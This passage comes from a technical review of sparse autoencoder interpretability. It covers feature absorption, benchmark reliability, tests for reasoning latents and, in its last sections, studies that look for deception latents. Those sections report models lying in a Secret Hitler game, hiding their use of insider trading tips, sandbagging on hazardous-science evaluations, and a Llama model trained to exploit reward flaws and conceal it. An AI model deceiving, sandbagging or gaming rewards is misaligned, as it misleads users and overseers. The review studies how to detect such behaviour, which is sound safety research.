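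With 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M, ConSDL took about 10 times as long per token to train as TopK and 22 times as long to run. Choi and colleagues have not tested it on models with billions of parameters.

There is also little reason to expect ConSDL to prevent absorption. Absorption lowers the L1 penalty regardless of how the latents' values are calculated, and a better optimizer is more likely to find the solution with the lower penalty. For nested concepts, ConSDL might produce the same absorption on every run.

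### What the SAEBench scores measure

Most of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs comes from *SAEBench*, which Karvonen and colleagues used to compare more than 200 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Besides the absorption test, three others are relevant to correlated concepts.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) is the most direct test of whether a sparse autoencoder separates co-occurring concepts. Researchers train a probe to recognise a profession from data in which profession and gender coincide, so the probe learns to use both. They then zero a few latents associated with gender and measure how much better the probe identifies the profession. If those latents represent only gender, zeroing them should remove the bias without harming the probe's ability to identify the profession.

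Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one probe for each of several classes, such as professions. It zeroes the latents most important to one probe and compares the damage to that probe with that to the others. A high score should mean that each class has its own latents.

RAVEL, which Karvonen and colleagues adapted from earlier work, tests whether editing one fact about an entity changes its other facts. For example, a clean edit might change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leave its answer for the language spoken there as French. This is a demanding test of separation because country and language are strongly correlated.

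Matryoshka SAEs scored best on all of these tests for Gemma-2-2B at typical L0 values. On SCR, most other designs scored worse as their width increased, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. The SCR advantage did not appear on Pythia-160M, and Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model representing the tested concepts less well.

When Chanin and colleagues varied the weights of their balanced SAEs, TPP scores were best at a multiple of about 0.75, while SCR scores kept improving at higher values. This disagreement is puzzling because both tests are supposed to measure how well an SAE separates concepts.

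### A benchmark with known features

To check such scores against the truth, researchers can use *SynthSAEBench*, the set of 16,384 artificial features from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso.

Correlated features are difficult to generate because each must keep its own frequency. The benchmark first draws one bell-curve number $g_i$ for each feature, with correlations between the numbers, and turns the feature on if its number is above a threshold:

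$$g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma), \qquad \text{feature } i \text{ is on if } g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the feature's intended frequency and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts it into a threshold. For a frequency of 5%, the threshold is 1.645. Two such features with a correlation of 0.5 in $\Sigma$ would fire together on about 1.2% of inputs, roughly five times the 0.25% expected by chance. Storing a correlation for every pair of 16,384 features would be slow, so the benchmark derives all the correlations from 25 shared random factors.

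The benchmark then arranges 10,880 of the features in a hierarchy of 128 trees, where each parent has four children and the trees go three levels below the root. It turns off any child whose parent is off, and if several children of one parent would fire, it keeps one at random. Because these rules remove some firings, the benchmark raises the children's initial probabilities to preserve the intended frequencies. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's.

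It then scores an SAE in two ways:

- **Direction score (MCC).** Pair latents with features one to one so that their directions match as well as possible, then average the absolute cosines.
- **Firing score (F1).** Treat each latent as a detector for the feature its decoder direction matches best, and average the F1 scores.

An SAE needs to do well on both the direction score and the firing score. In the simple case of full absorption, the parent's latent keeps a perfect decoder direction, so its direction score is 1.0 even though it fails to fire on some inputs that contain the parent concept. These misses show up in the firing score as lower recall.

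Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, using five random seeds at each L0 from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs had the best direction and firing scores but reconstructed the data poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed similarly. Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor scores for its latents. Packing the features into fewer dimensions improved its reconstruction but made its latents worse, so it was apparently fitting accidental overlaps between features.

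Even the Matryoshka SAEs had a firing score of only about 0.88 at best, compared with 0.97 for linear probes trained with labels. The features are linear directions by construction, so a failure of the linear representation hypothesis can't explain the gap. The benchmark is also easier than a real model in one important respect, because it assigns directions without regard to which features are correlated and so never tests features that co-occur and also point in similar directions.

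### Which scores tracked the truth

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six *SAEBench* scores by rerunning each test on the same SAE with different random seeds, following the scores as SAEs trained, and comparing versions of the tests with the ground truth on *SynthSAEBench*. The last check used 35 trained SAEs and a perfect one built by hand from the true features.

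The second column of the table shows how far apart the scores of two single runs must be before we can trust the difference. These values come from a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. The last column shows how closely each score's ranking of the artificial SAEs matched the direction score's ranking, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Score | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with the direction score |
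|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.035 | +0.70 |
| *sae-probes*, one latent | 0.004 | Not tested separately |
| SCR, zeroing 10 latents | 0.031 | +0.65 |
| SCR, zeroing 500 latents | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| TPP, zeroing 500 latents | 0.039 | +0.60 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.004 | Could not be tested |
| Explanation score | 0.016 | Could not be tested |

Even with 10 latents zeroed, a setting where SCR looks reasonable, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. SCR's correlation with the truth also ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed the artificial model. One likely reason is that a perfect SAE has only one latent for the unwanted concept, so the test also zeroes others that have little to do with it.

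TPP had almost no correlation with the direction score when it zeroed 10 latents (−0.03). The correlation was +0.60 with 500 latents, but this is weak evidence for TPP because it also gave a correlation of +0.71 on features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn. Both SCR and TPP scores also fell during training when they zeroed 500 latents, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin recommends against using either SCR or TPP.

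The most reliable score was *sae-probes*, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. But sparse probing has a ceiling. On single features, probes with 16 latents were more than 99% accurate for almost every artificial SAE, even though the SAEs' direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Small improvements are hard to detect with any of these tests. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of nested groups, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants with any confidence. Four of these measured reconstruction, which is a poor indicator of clean latents. The others were two versions of *sae-probes* and the overall RAVEL score.

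These results weaken the case for Matryoshka SAEs but don't overturn it. Their lead on SCR and TPP is now weak evidence, but they also lead on RAVEL and *SynthSAEBench*. On *sae-probes*, Choi and colleagues found no advantage for Matryoshka SAEs in the two small language models they tested. With one latent, the average AUROC on Pythia-160M was 0.72 for both Matryoshka and TopK, and on GPT-2 small it was 0.74 for Matryoshka and 0.75 for TopK. The evidence for balanced Matryoshka SAEs is weaker, since part of it came from TPP.

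Chanin did not audit the absorption score because it is meant to diagnose one fault rather than measure overall quality. It is still useful for diagnosing that fault, alongside precision.

### Matching the method to the correlation

No method does best on every kind of correlation, and nobody has compared all of them on one large language model. The choices below are based on both the experimental results and the calculations of what each loss rewards.

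| Expected relation | What to try first | Main risk | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept nested in another | A Matryoshka SAE, or a Tree SAE if explicit pairs would help; compare with BatchTopK at a higher L0 | Hedging in the inner groups, or dead latents in a Tree SAE | Recall on each specific case, and precision |
| Positively correlated, but each often appears alone | A wide BatchTopK or JumpReLU SAE with a well-chosen L0 | Mixing if L0 is too low | Examples with only one of the concepts |
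| Negatively correlated | The same; a stronger L1 penalty does not help | Latents that subtract the other concept | The latent's decoder direction, compared with a probe for the other concept |
| Several kinds at once, or unknown | A balanced Matryoshka SAE with a multiple of about 0.75 | One set of weights will not suit every feature | *sae-probes*, RAVEL and absorption, over several seeds |
| Mostly independent, but latents change between runs | ConSDL, if the model is small enough | High cost, and no tests on correlated features | Agreement between seeds, and labelled examples |
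| Almost always together | New examples that separate the concepts, before any SAE | Every method may learn the same blend | A probe trained on equal numbers of all four cases |

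## Picking a latent for a behaviour and testing it without the usual cues

Researchers can test a latent for "starts with S" by labelling every token. But behaviours such as reasoning and refusing extend over whole passages and take many forms, so researchers usually look for a latent by comparing texts that show the behaviour with texts that don't. This is quick, but it often finds a latent for something that accompanies the behaviour, such as a stock phrase.

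### Contrastive selection

Contrastive selection ranks latents by how differently they fire on the two sets of text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined how well it works for reasoning. For each latent, they took its highest value on any token of a text and calculated a standard measure called Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{with}} - \bar a_{\text{without}}}{s}$$

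The numerator is the difference between the latent's average values on the two sets, and $s$ is the typical spread within a set. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. They kept the 100 latents with the highest $d$ as candidates.

A latent for a single word can do very well on this measure. Suppose a latent fires only on "wait", always at strength 1, and the word appears in half of the reasoning excerpts and 5% of the others. Its $d$ is about 1.17. That is higher than the average for the top 100 latents in each of the 14 main settings that Ma and colleagues tested, where the averages ranged from 0.68 to 1.04.

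Their two sets of text also differed in more than reasoning. One contained worked solutions to maths problems, or answers to general questions with the reasoning written out, while the other was ordinary web text, so a latent for mathematical notation or formal explanation would rank highly too.

Matching the texts more closely doesn't always solve the problem. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) compared 1,000 reasoning attempts that earned a high reward in training with 1,000 that earned a low one. A final answer appeared in a box in 99% of the high-reward attempts and 69% of the low-reward ones. A classifier that used only the words had an AUROC of 0.75 on new examples. Another used only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed answer, and averaged 0.70, though with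 wide variation. A latent that separates good reasoning from bad in these texts may therefore represent only that the solution is finished.

### Why a sparse code keeps the cue

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect cues. They describe the activation on a reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as "wait", and $g$ is everything that varies from one wording to another. The varied part is spread at random over $k-1$ directions, at right angles to the cue and to one another, and its expected squared length is 1. The SAE already has a perfect dictionary, with one latent for each direction, and chooses the latents' values $z$ to minimize

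$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Because the directions are at right angles, the penalty acts on each one separately. It reduces every value by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero. The cue has all its strength in one direction, so it keeps a value of $a - \lambda/2$. The varied part has a typical value of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ in each direction, so more of its values fall below $\lambda/2$ as $k$ grows.

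The theorem limits how much of the varied part's energy (its squared length) survives on average:

$$\text{surviving share} \le \frac{2\,\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Here $\phi(u)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $u$. With $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, the cut-off is 0.3. The last column of the table comes from an exact formula in the proof.

| Directions in the varied part | Typical value in each | $u$ | Upper limit on the surviving share | Exact share |
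|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 17.3% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 0.30% | 0.04% |

A cue of strength 1 would keep a value of 0.7, or 49% of its energy. TopK SAEs have a similar problem because they can keep only a few directions. If the varied part has 1,000 directions and 10 latents can fire, a second theorem limits the surviving share to about 17%.

Here the dictionary is correct, but the behaviour is spread too thinly to be worth representing. This differs from absorption, where a child's latent takes over its parent's direction.

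The argument assumes, however, that the cue is the only thing all the wordings share. If the model had a direction for reasoning that was active whatever the wording, a sparse code could keep it with no greater sparsity penalty than the cue. The theorem therefore explains how an SAE can miss a behaviour that the model represents in a scattered way, but it gives no reason to expect an SAE to miss one with its own direction. An SAE might still blend that direction with the cue if the two nearly always co-occurred. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments, which provide the main evidence.

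### Inserting the cue into other text

A latent that represents reasoning shouldn't fire just because a few words are added to a text that contains no reasoning. Ma and colleagues found the tokens that most strongly activated each candidate latent and inserted three of them into web text, at the start, scattered through it or in place of other words. They also tried short phrases, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. For each latent, they recorded the largest effect any insertion produced.

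They did this in 22 settings, covering six models and several layers, datasets and ranking methods. In the 14 main settings, insertion activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates. These figures include effects as small as $d = 0.2$, and choosing the strongest of several insertions makes small effects easier to find. Between 23% and 66% of the candidates showed a large effect.

The results also depended on the model. In two older Gemma models, 43–56% of candidates responded to insertion, but at most 8% showed a large effect. The cues were not always single words, so a latent that does not respond to inserted tokens needs further testing.

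### Counterexamples and paraphrases

For candidates that did not respond to insertion, Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, to search for counterexamples. They gave it the tokens and passages that most activated a latent and had it propose what the latent was detecting. Gemini then wrote two kinds of text:

- **Texts without reasoning that fit the proposal.** One of these counted as a false positive if it activated the latent to more than half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts.
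- **Paraphrases of the latent's top reasoning passages.** These were meant to keep the reasoning and change the wording. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the latent stayed below 5% of that maximum.

The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three of each. In the main settings, the researchers tested 248 of the 364 candidates that had not responded to insertion, and none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Another 126 candidates from the other eight settings also failed. Many latents responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

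These failures are good evidence against the labels that contrastive selection would have given the latents. They are weaker evidence about SAEs in general, partly because Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and made the final classification. A positive control would help check whether the test is too harsh, which it would be if a detector already known to track its concept also failed after ten rounds of searching.

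In a small steering study on Gemma-3-12B, the researchers added each of the top three latents at twice its maximum value and measured accuracy on two sets of difficult questions. Without steering, the model correctly answered 26.7% of the questions from a maths competition (AIME) and 37.9% of a set of science questions (GPQA). The table shows how steering changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Latent | Change on AIME | Change on GPQA |
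|---|---|---|
| 1053 | −6.7 | −24.3 |
| 0 | −16.7 | −17.7 |
| 578 | none | −4.6 |

Some of these changes are large, although the abstract describes them as minimal. Guessing on GPQA's four-option questions would give 25%, so the score of 13.6% with latent 1053 suggests steering damaged the model's ability to give a usable answer. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports a similar effect in another reasoning model, where suppressing the most active latents disrupted mathematical formatting and boxed answers. A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a latent represents reasoning, and Ma and colleagues do not treat steering as a reliable test of this.

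### A procedure for testing a candidate

1. **Match the two sets of text.** Make them as similar as possible in topic, length and format. Then train one classifier on the words alone and another on length and format. If either can separate the sets, a latent could do so without representing the behaviour.

2. **Select and score on different texts.** Nagilla and colleagues measured how cleanly their two groups separated on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.005 using all the latents and 0.79 after they had picked the latents that best separated the same examples. Much of such an increase can come from the selection itself.

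3. **Insert the suspected cue.** Find the tokens and phrases on which the latent fires most and add them to texts without the behaviour. Add unrelated words in the same positions to other copies, since any disruption of a text may change its activations.

4. **Write new texts from the latent's label.** If the label is right, they should activate the latent. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent labelled as detecting third-person singular verbs. Texts written from that label failed to activate it, because it was really responding to the word "Hates" in film titles.

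5. **Search for errors in both directions.** Use texts that have the cue without the behaviour, and paraphrases that have the behaviour without the cue. Someone should check that each paraphrase still contains the behaviour, preferably without knowing whether the latent fired.

6. **Report rates as well as examples.** *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) measures how often a latent fires across paraphrases, how much its strength varies relative to its average, and how strongly it responds to its target compared with a close alternative. That study used latents for names, but the same measures would work for a behaviour.

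7. **Give a linear probe the same examples.** If a probe trained on matched texts succeeds where the latent fails, the model's activations contain the distinction and the latent has missed it. If both fail, the model may not represent the behaviour separately at that layer.

8. **Ablate and steer last.** Try several strengths and more than one prompt format. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) follows this order for latents that predict errors on multiple-choice questions, screening them for artifacts before testing whether changing them corrects the model's answers.

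### Is the definition too strict?

Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning feature to fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text. It must not respond to phrases that merely accompany reasoning, and it must keep firing when a paraphrase preserves the logic. They call this definition intentionally strict.

The criteria seem about right for a claim that one latent isolates reasoning. They amount to running the firing test on difficult examples, since ordinary ones provide little evidence when a behaviour has a regular cue. A monitor that stops working when the wording changes would also be of little use.

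But a model might represent reasoning without any single latent meeting the definition. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) trained a small neural network to read many latents together and predict whether a step of reasoning was correct. It was at least 10% more accurate than always choosing the more common answer. This shows that the latents together carry some relevant information, but not that any one of them isolates correct reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out reasoning that is spread over many latents, or latents that respond to both a cue and the reasoning.

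Some behaviours are also hard to separate from their wording. "Wait, that can't be right" is a stock phrase, but writing it can also be a way of reconsidering. If we insert the phrase into a web page, the model may correctly represent that the writer is having second thoughts. If we remove it from a solution, we may remove the reconsideration too. Such counterexamples test the latent against our idea of reasoning, which may differ from how the model represents it.

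The pass-or-fail verdict is probably the larger problem. A latent that misses one paraphrase in twenty could get the same failing verdict as one that misses them all, although the first might be a useful detector. Error rates on examples chosen in advance would distinguish them.

### Controlling the correlation

Tests on a finished SAE can reveal a cue, but not how much correlation caused the problem. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) controlled the correlation directly in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They used a grammar to generate about 382,000 sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present tense, positive and about science. They could set the correlation between two labels, such as "positive" and "science", anywhere from 0 to 1 by including some combinations more often.

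They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For each concept, they found the latent whose values correlated best with the labels. Linear probes did better than the SAEs until the correlation between concepts reached about 0.9. One of the SAEs, SpADE, has a design that assumes less about the geometry of concepts. Its scores and those of the probes stayed level up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined.

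Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the difference between the activations of two sentences, scored about the same even when one pair of concepts had a correlation of 1. But the score is an average over all four concepts, so it doesn't show that the autoencoders separated the correlated pair.

Most latents predicted only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. A k-sparse probe's performance generally kept improving until it used about ten latents, even though the sentences were simple and the concepts clear.

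Mueller and colleagues then steered with the best latent for each concept, setting it to five times its maximum. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change in a final-layer probe's score for label $j$ when they raise the latent for label $i$, the latent's selectivity is

$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ij}|}$$

where the sum covers the labels of the other three concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the SAE and the correlation. Since the sum covers seven to nine labels, a selectivity of 0.25 means that a typical side effect is roughly half as large as the intended effect.

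Correlation in the SAE's training data does not seem to explain these side effects. They were already present when the correlation was 0.1, and raising it to 0.9 improved average selectivity in four of six comparisons. The latents also did not interfere with one another, because the effect of steering with two together was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. A latent that responds to only one concept can still change several when used for steering, possibly because the latents that best detect a concept in the input are not the ones that control it in the output.

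### Testing new combinations

A detector may also rely on a correlation without anyone noticing until the correlation no longer holds. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by withholding certain combinations of concepts from the training data.

Their smallest example has three concepts, with two active at a time. The task is to tell whether the first is strongly present. The training data pair the second concept with either the first or the third, but never pair the first with the third, so a detector can partly rely on the other two concepts. The test data then pair the first with the third.

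The experiments used 50 to 10,000 artificial concepts, compressed into fewer dimensions. When the researchers supplied the true directions and solved for the active concepts separately on each input, accuracy on new combinations was about 97% regardless of the number of concepts. The activations therefore contained enough information to do the task. With up to 500 concepts, the same approach with learned directions reached 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With many more concepts, it did worse than the probe. SAE latents had no consistent advantage over the raw activations.

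To find the cause, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's decoder directions and replaced its encoder with the slower calculation for each input. This hardly helped, because the directions were wrong. In a test with 100 concepts, more training data let the slower method recover the concepts almost perfectly, while SAEs still did worse. Choi and colleagues built ConSDL on the slower method, but their artificial tests did not include correlated features.

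The linear probe's failure matters to anyone who uses one as a reference. When many concepts share a space, a boundary that looks straight on familiar combinations of concepts may fail on new ones, so it is best to train the probe on as many combinations as possible.

This has not been tested properly in real language. On eight ordinary text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the slower method averaged 95.8% accuracy, a linear probe 95.6% and a TopK SAE 94.6%, but these tasks don't withhold any combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues knew of no public natural-language benchmark that does. The closest evidence comes from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, which tested latents for whether a question can be answered and found that they transferred inconsistently to new domains.

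### The text an SAE learns from

An SAE can also miss a behaviour because its training text contains too few examples of it. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues studied this in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), using refusal in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained two SAEs on the same layer with the same settings (32,768 latents and 400 million tokens), one on web text and the other on conversations with chatbots.

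For comparison, they estimated a "refusal direction" by subtracting the model's average activation after harmless instructions from its average after harmful ones. They then tried to rebuild this direction from a few latents of each SAE. They needed more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to rebuild it better than one latent from the chat SAE did. In a test on 100 harmful instructions, removing the chat SAE latent direction closest to the refusal direction reduced refusals slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself.

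The chat SAE's closest latent fired mostly at the end of harmful requests, while the web-text SAE's closest latent fired on words such as "bomb" and seemed to represent harm more generally. Kissane and colleagues suggest that web text often mentions harm but seldom contains harmful instructions, so an SAE with limited width is unlikely to learn a separate latent for the instructions. The SAE's training text mattered more than the version of the model, since an SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text.

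The chat SAE's latent could represent either a harmful request or the model's intention to refuse, because the two usually occur together in these conversations. Telling them apart would require harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. The study also used a single small model and trained only one SAE for each condition, so some of the difference could be due to the random seed.

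Specialized text can help in other fields too. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than general ones and had latents for specific concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. But better reconstruction doesn't guarantee cleaner latents, and medical questions have strong correlations of their own, such as between diseases and their usual symptoms.

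A small specialized dataset may also produce latents that don't reappear in another run. Ghosh and Mathai (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on different amounts of text with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents with a strict match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction quality often came close to the reference with much less data, so it is a poor guide to when the latents have stabilized.

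The alternative is a much wider SAE trained on general text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained a 2.1-million-latent SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4o on 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, then applied it to conversations. This avoids selecting training text for one behaviour, but few researchers could afford to train an SAE on this scale.

Choosing an SAE's training text to study a particular behaviour can also produce a misleading result. Nagilla and colleagues trained an SAE on high-reward and low-reward reasoning attempts, and some of its latents separated the two groups. A general SAE for the same model had no latent that met their threshold for separating the groups. They conclude that the SAE they trained had largely fitted the difference between finished and unfinished solutions in its training examples.

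For an SAE to separate a behaviour from its cue, its training text should include each without the other, and a few such examples are unlikely to be enough. By the earlier calculation, an SAE with a penalty of 0.05 per active latent separates them only if one appears without the other in more than one in eleven of the cases where either appears. If the text contained a million cases of the two together, it would need more than 100,000 with only one of them.

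## Looking for deception among the latents

Deception is harder to find than reasoning or refusal because a lie usually looks like an ordinary statement. "I posted the cheque on Monday" reads the same whether or not it is true. Researchers have found many latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal". These would be very useful if they fired whenever a model lied, but some do not fire even during plain lies. Others have helped a company find real misconduct by its models.

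### Talk about deceit and the act itself

Deception requires a false statement, knowledge that it is false, and an intent to mislead, although researchers disagree about how strictly to apply these criteria when labeling examples. A model that gets a date wrong is only mistaken. A model that writes lines for a con artist produces false sentences but does not mislead the user who asked for them. A model that refuses to reveal a password withholds information without saying anything false.

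Words for deceit appear in text alongside crime, politics, secrecy, fiction and role-play. Much of this text is honest, such as an accurate newspaper report of a fraud. The fraudster's own letters were deceptive but probably never mentioned deceit. A model can therefore easily recognise talk about deceit, but the wording of a deceptive text often doesn't show that it is deceptive.

Suppose an SAE has a latent for A, talk about deceit, but none for B, a direction that is active when the current speaker is lying. If B is active in, say, 5% of passages that talk about deceit and 0.1% of the rest, the earlier formula for a missing latent suggests that A's latent will contain only 0.049 of B's direction. The latent would respond about twenty times as strongly to talk about deceit as to lying, but anyone reading its top examples would still label it "deception".

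### The first deception latents

In 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on a middle layer of its chat model Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAEs included latents for manipulation, secrecy, treacherous turns, and hiding one's strength while biding one's time. The texts that activated these latents most strongly mostly discussed deceit. The "treacherous turns" latent fired on a complaint about platforms that add advertising once they dominate a market, and the "biding time" latent fired on film dialogue about revenge.

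Steering some of these latents also changed the model's behaviour. When the researchers raised the secrecy latent to five times its highest observed value, Sonnet planned in its private notes to lie to the user. In another test, they asked Sonnet to forget a word, and it claimed it had, although a language model can't delete part of its input. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. Raising that latent to twice its maximum made Sonnet repeat the word and explain that it could not forget. Raising a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

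This result comes from a single prompt, and neither of the latents that corrected the answer represents deception. Sonnet may also not have known its claim was false until something led it to consider the question.

The researchers argued that a model trained on many stories of betrayal should have latents for betrayal, so finding them is weak evidence about whether the model is dangerous. They had not shown that any of the latents was useful for safety, and they thought it more important to learn when the latents activate than to show that they exist. A latent for harmful AI, for example, might activate because the model is explaining that it is harmless. They also warned that the results could change if an SAE grouped the finer concepts related to dishonesty differently.

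One of their own examples shows how easy it is to read too much into a label. When they asked Sonnet about itself, one of the most active latents had a label about people saying "I'm fine" without meaning it. Its activity could reflect insincerity, but it could also reflect the fact that, in ordinary text, such replies follow questions about how someone is doing.

### A game that rewards lying

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested deception latents on lies that are easy to verify. They adapted Secret Hitler, a game in which players with secret loyalties elect a president. The model reads an invented record of the first five rounds and learns that it is the Fascist Leader, who wins by becoming president. The other players then demand to know which party it belongs to. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the new president can pardon offenders.

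All 38 models lied at least once. Grok 3 lied least, in two of its ten trials. But each model had only 2 to 30 trials, and with two trials, a model that lies half the time has a one in four chance of lying in both. The models were also told to play ruthlessly to win, and the researchers acknowledge that the results therefore can't show whether models lie spontaneously. This matters less for testing latents, which mainly requires a clear false statement from a model that has been told the truth.

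They looked inside Gemma 2 using Gemma Scope latents whose automatic labels mentioned deceit. A latent for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. Latents for "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", falsehoods in political speech and misinformation in the news did not fire in most of the lies. These latents also did not fire when Gemma was only reading another model's lies, in selected transcripts from an earlier study where GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, hid its use of inside information.

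The paper gives no firing rates, which makes "most" hard to interpret. It also lacks an important control, in which the model plays a Liberal and truthfully says so, so the secrecy latent may have been responding to the game's hidden roles rather than to the lie. The silent latents are stronger evidence because they did not fire in cases that their labels seem to cover.

### Steering that did not stop the lies

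DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying, using an SAE from Goodfire, an interpretability company. They replaced the political parties with Snails and Slugs and adjusted more than 100 latents related to deception, identity and concealment, on a scale from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (fully raised). The model usually still claimed to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. It lied whether the latent for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1 or +1. With the same controls, turning down a latent for bananas did suppress mentions of bananas.

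DeLeeuw and colleagues report three exceptions:

- Fully suppressing three latents at once occasionally stopped the lie, but the output became barely coherent.
- Raising a latent for articles and linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions that sounded like public apologies.
- Raising a latent for people falling for tricks made the model lie on prompts where it had been honest.

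The second exception shows why such tests need controls. Adjusting 100 latents in both directions gives 200 settings. If the unsteered model confessed on 2% of trials, running each setting once would produce about four confessions even if steering had no effect.

A similar problem arises in a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. Llama 3.3 70B answered 58.6% of questions about hazardous science and computer security correctly under normal instructions, but only 15.6% when instructed to underperform. Steering with some latents related to sandbagging or evaluation restored part of the lost accuracy. Raising a latent for Japanese emoticons did too, which suggests that some of the effect comes from disrupting the instruction rather than removing an intention to deceive.

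The two halves of the Secret Agenda study are also difficult to combine, because the detailed activation results come from Gemma and the steering results from Llama. If the Llama latents were also inactive during the lies, turning them down would remove nothing. The failed suppression would then follow from the activation finding rather than independently support it.

### Trading latents and trading decisions

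In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave Llama 149 prompts that invited it to trade on inside information. They sorted its responses by whether it made the trade, identified a trade without making it, or did neither. They ranked latents by how much their average values differed between trades and refusals. Trades and refusals formed visibly separate clusters, and the researchers concluded that latents can be informative as a group even when their labels fail.

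But the four leading latents they list represent quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. A response that makes a trade has to state what to buy and how much, so these latents could separate the groups without representing anything about honesty. Making the trade is also not a lie. A better test would compare traders who admit to using the tip with traders who conceal it, so both groups contain the same trade. The researchers also used the same 149 examples to choose the leading latents and to display the separation, which tends to exaggerate the separation.

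### Concealing and confessing

A closer match comes from a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal this. The training data contain 3,573 prompts, each with one answer that conceals this objective and another that confesses it. An independent analysis averaged the model's activations over each answer and compared the two sets using a public SAE with about 65,000 latents. It reported that 43 latents passed a strict threshold corrected for the number tested.

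Each pair shares a prompt, so the difference can't come from the question's topic, but it can come from the wording of the answers. One of the 43 latents often fired on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on praise for the question before a change of subject. These are typical ways to avoid a question, but they also appear in honest answers.

The original Llama, which had not had the deceptive training, was also given the same answers. Half of the difference remained for the "excellent question" latent (0.020 out of 0.040), about an eighth for the stock-phrase latent, and almost none for another latent. The training had therefore changed how the model represented some of these texts. But the model was reading prepared answers, so the experiment can't show which latents would fire while it wrote deceptive answers of its own.

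When the analysis averaged over the whole conversation instead of the answer alone, the signal disappeared. This is probably due in part to dilution, since a difference of 0.040 shrinks to 0.004 if the answer makes up a tenth of the conversation. A test that compared each pair directly would cancel out the shared prompt, but the published code treats the two sets as unrelated, so variation between prompts counts as noise. The model also processes the answers differently when the question comes first, which may remove some of the difference. Anyone monitoring long conversations would need to decide in advance which tokens to examine.

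### Keeping a secret on instruction

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) reports much more successful steering. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it predicts the output of part of a layer from that part's input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations. Lim and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a secret key, told it to keep the key hidden, and then asked for it. They counted any answer that did not reveal the key as deceptive.

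They traced connections through the model from words such as "private" and "hidden", and kept 112 latents that could flip an answer. Lowering the ten most common ones made the model reveal the key every time. Lowering just two of these, one for confidentiality and one for obscuring information, had the same effect. Lowering other pairs from the top ten worked 46% of the time on average.

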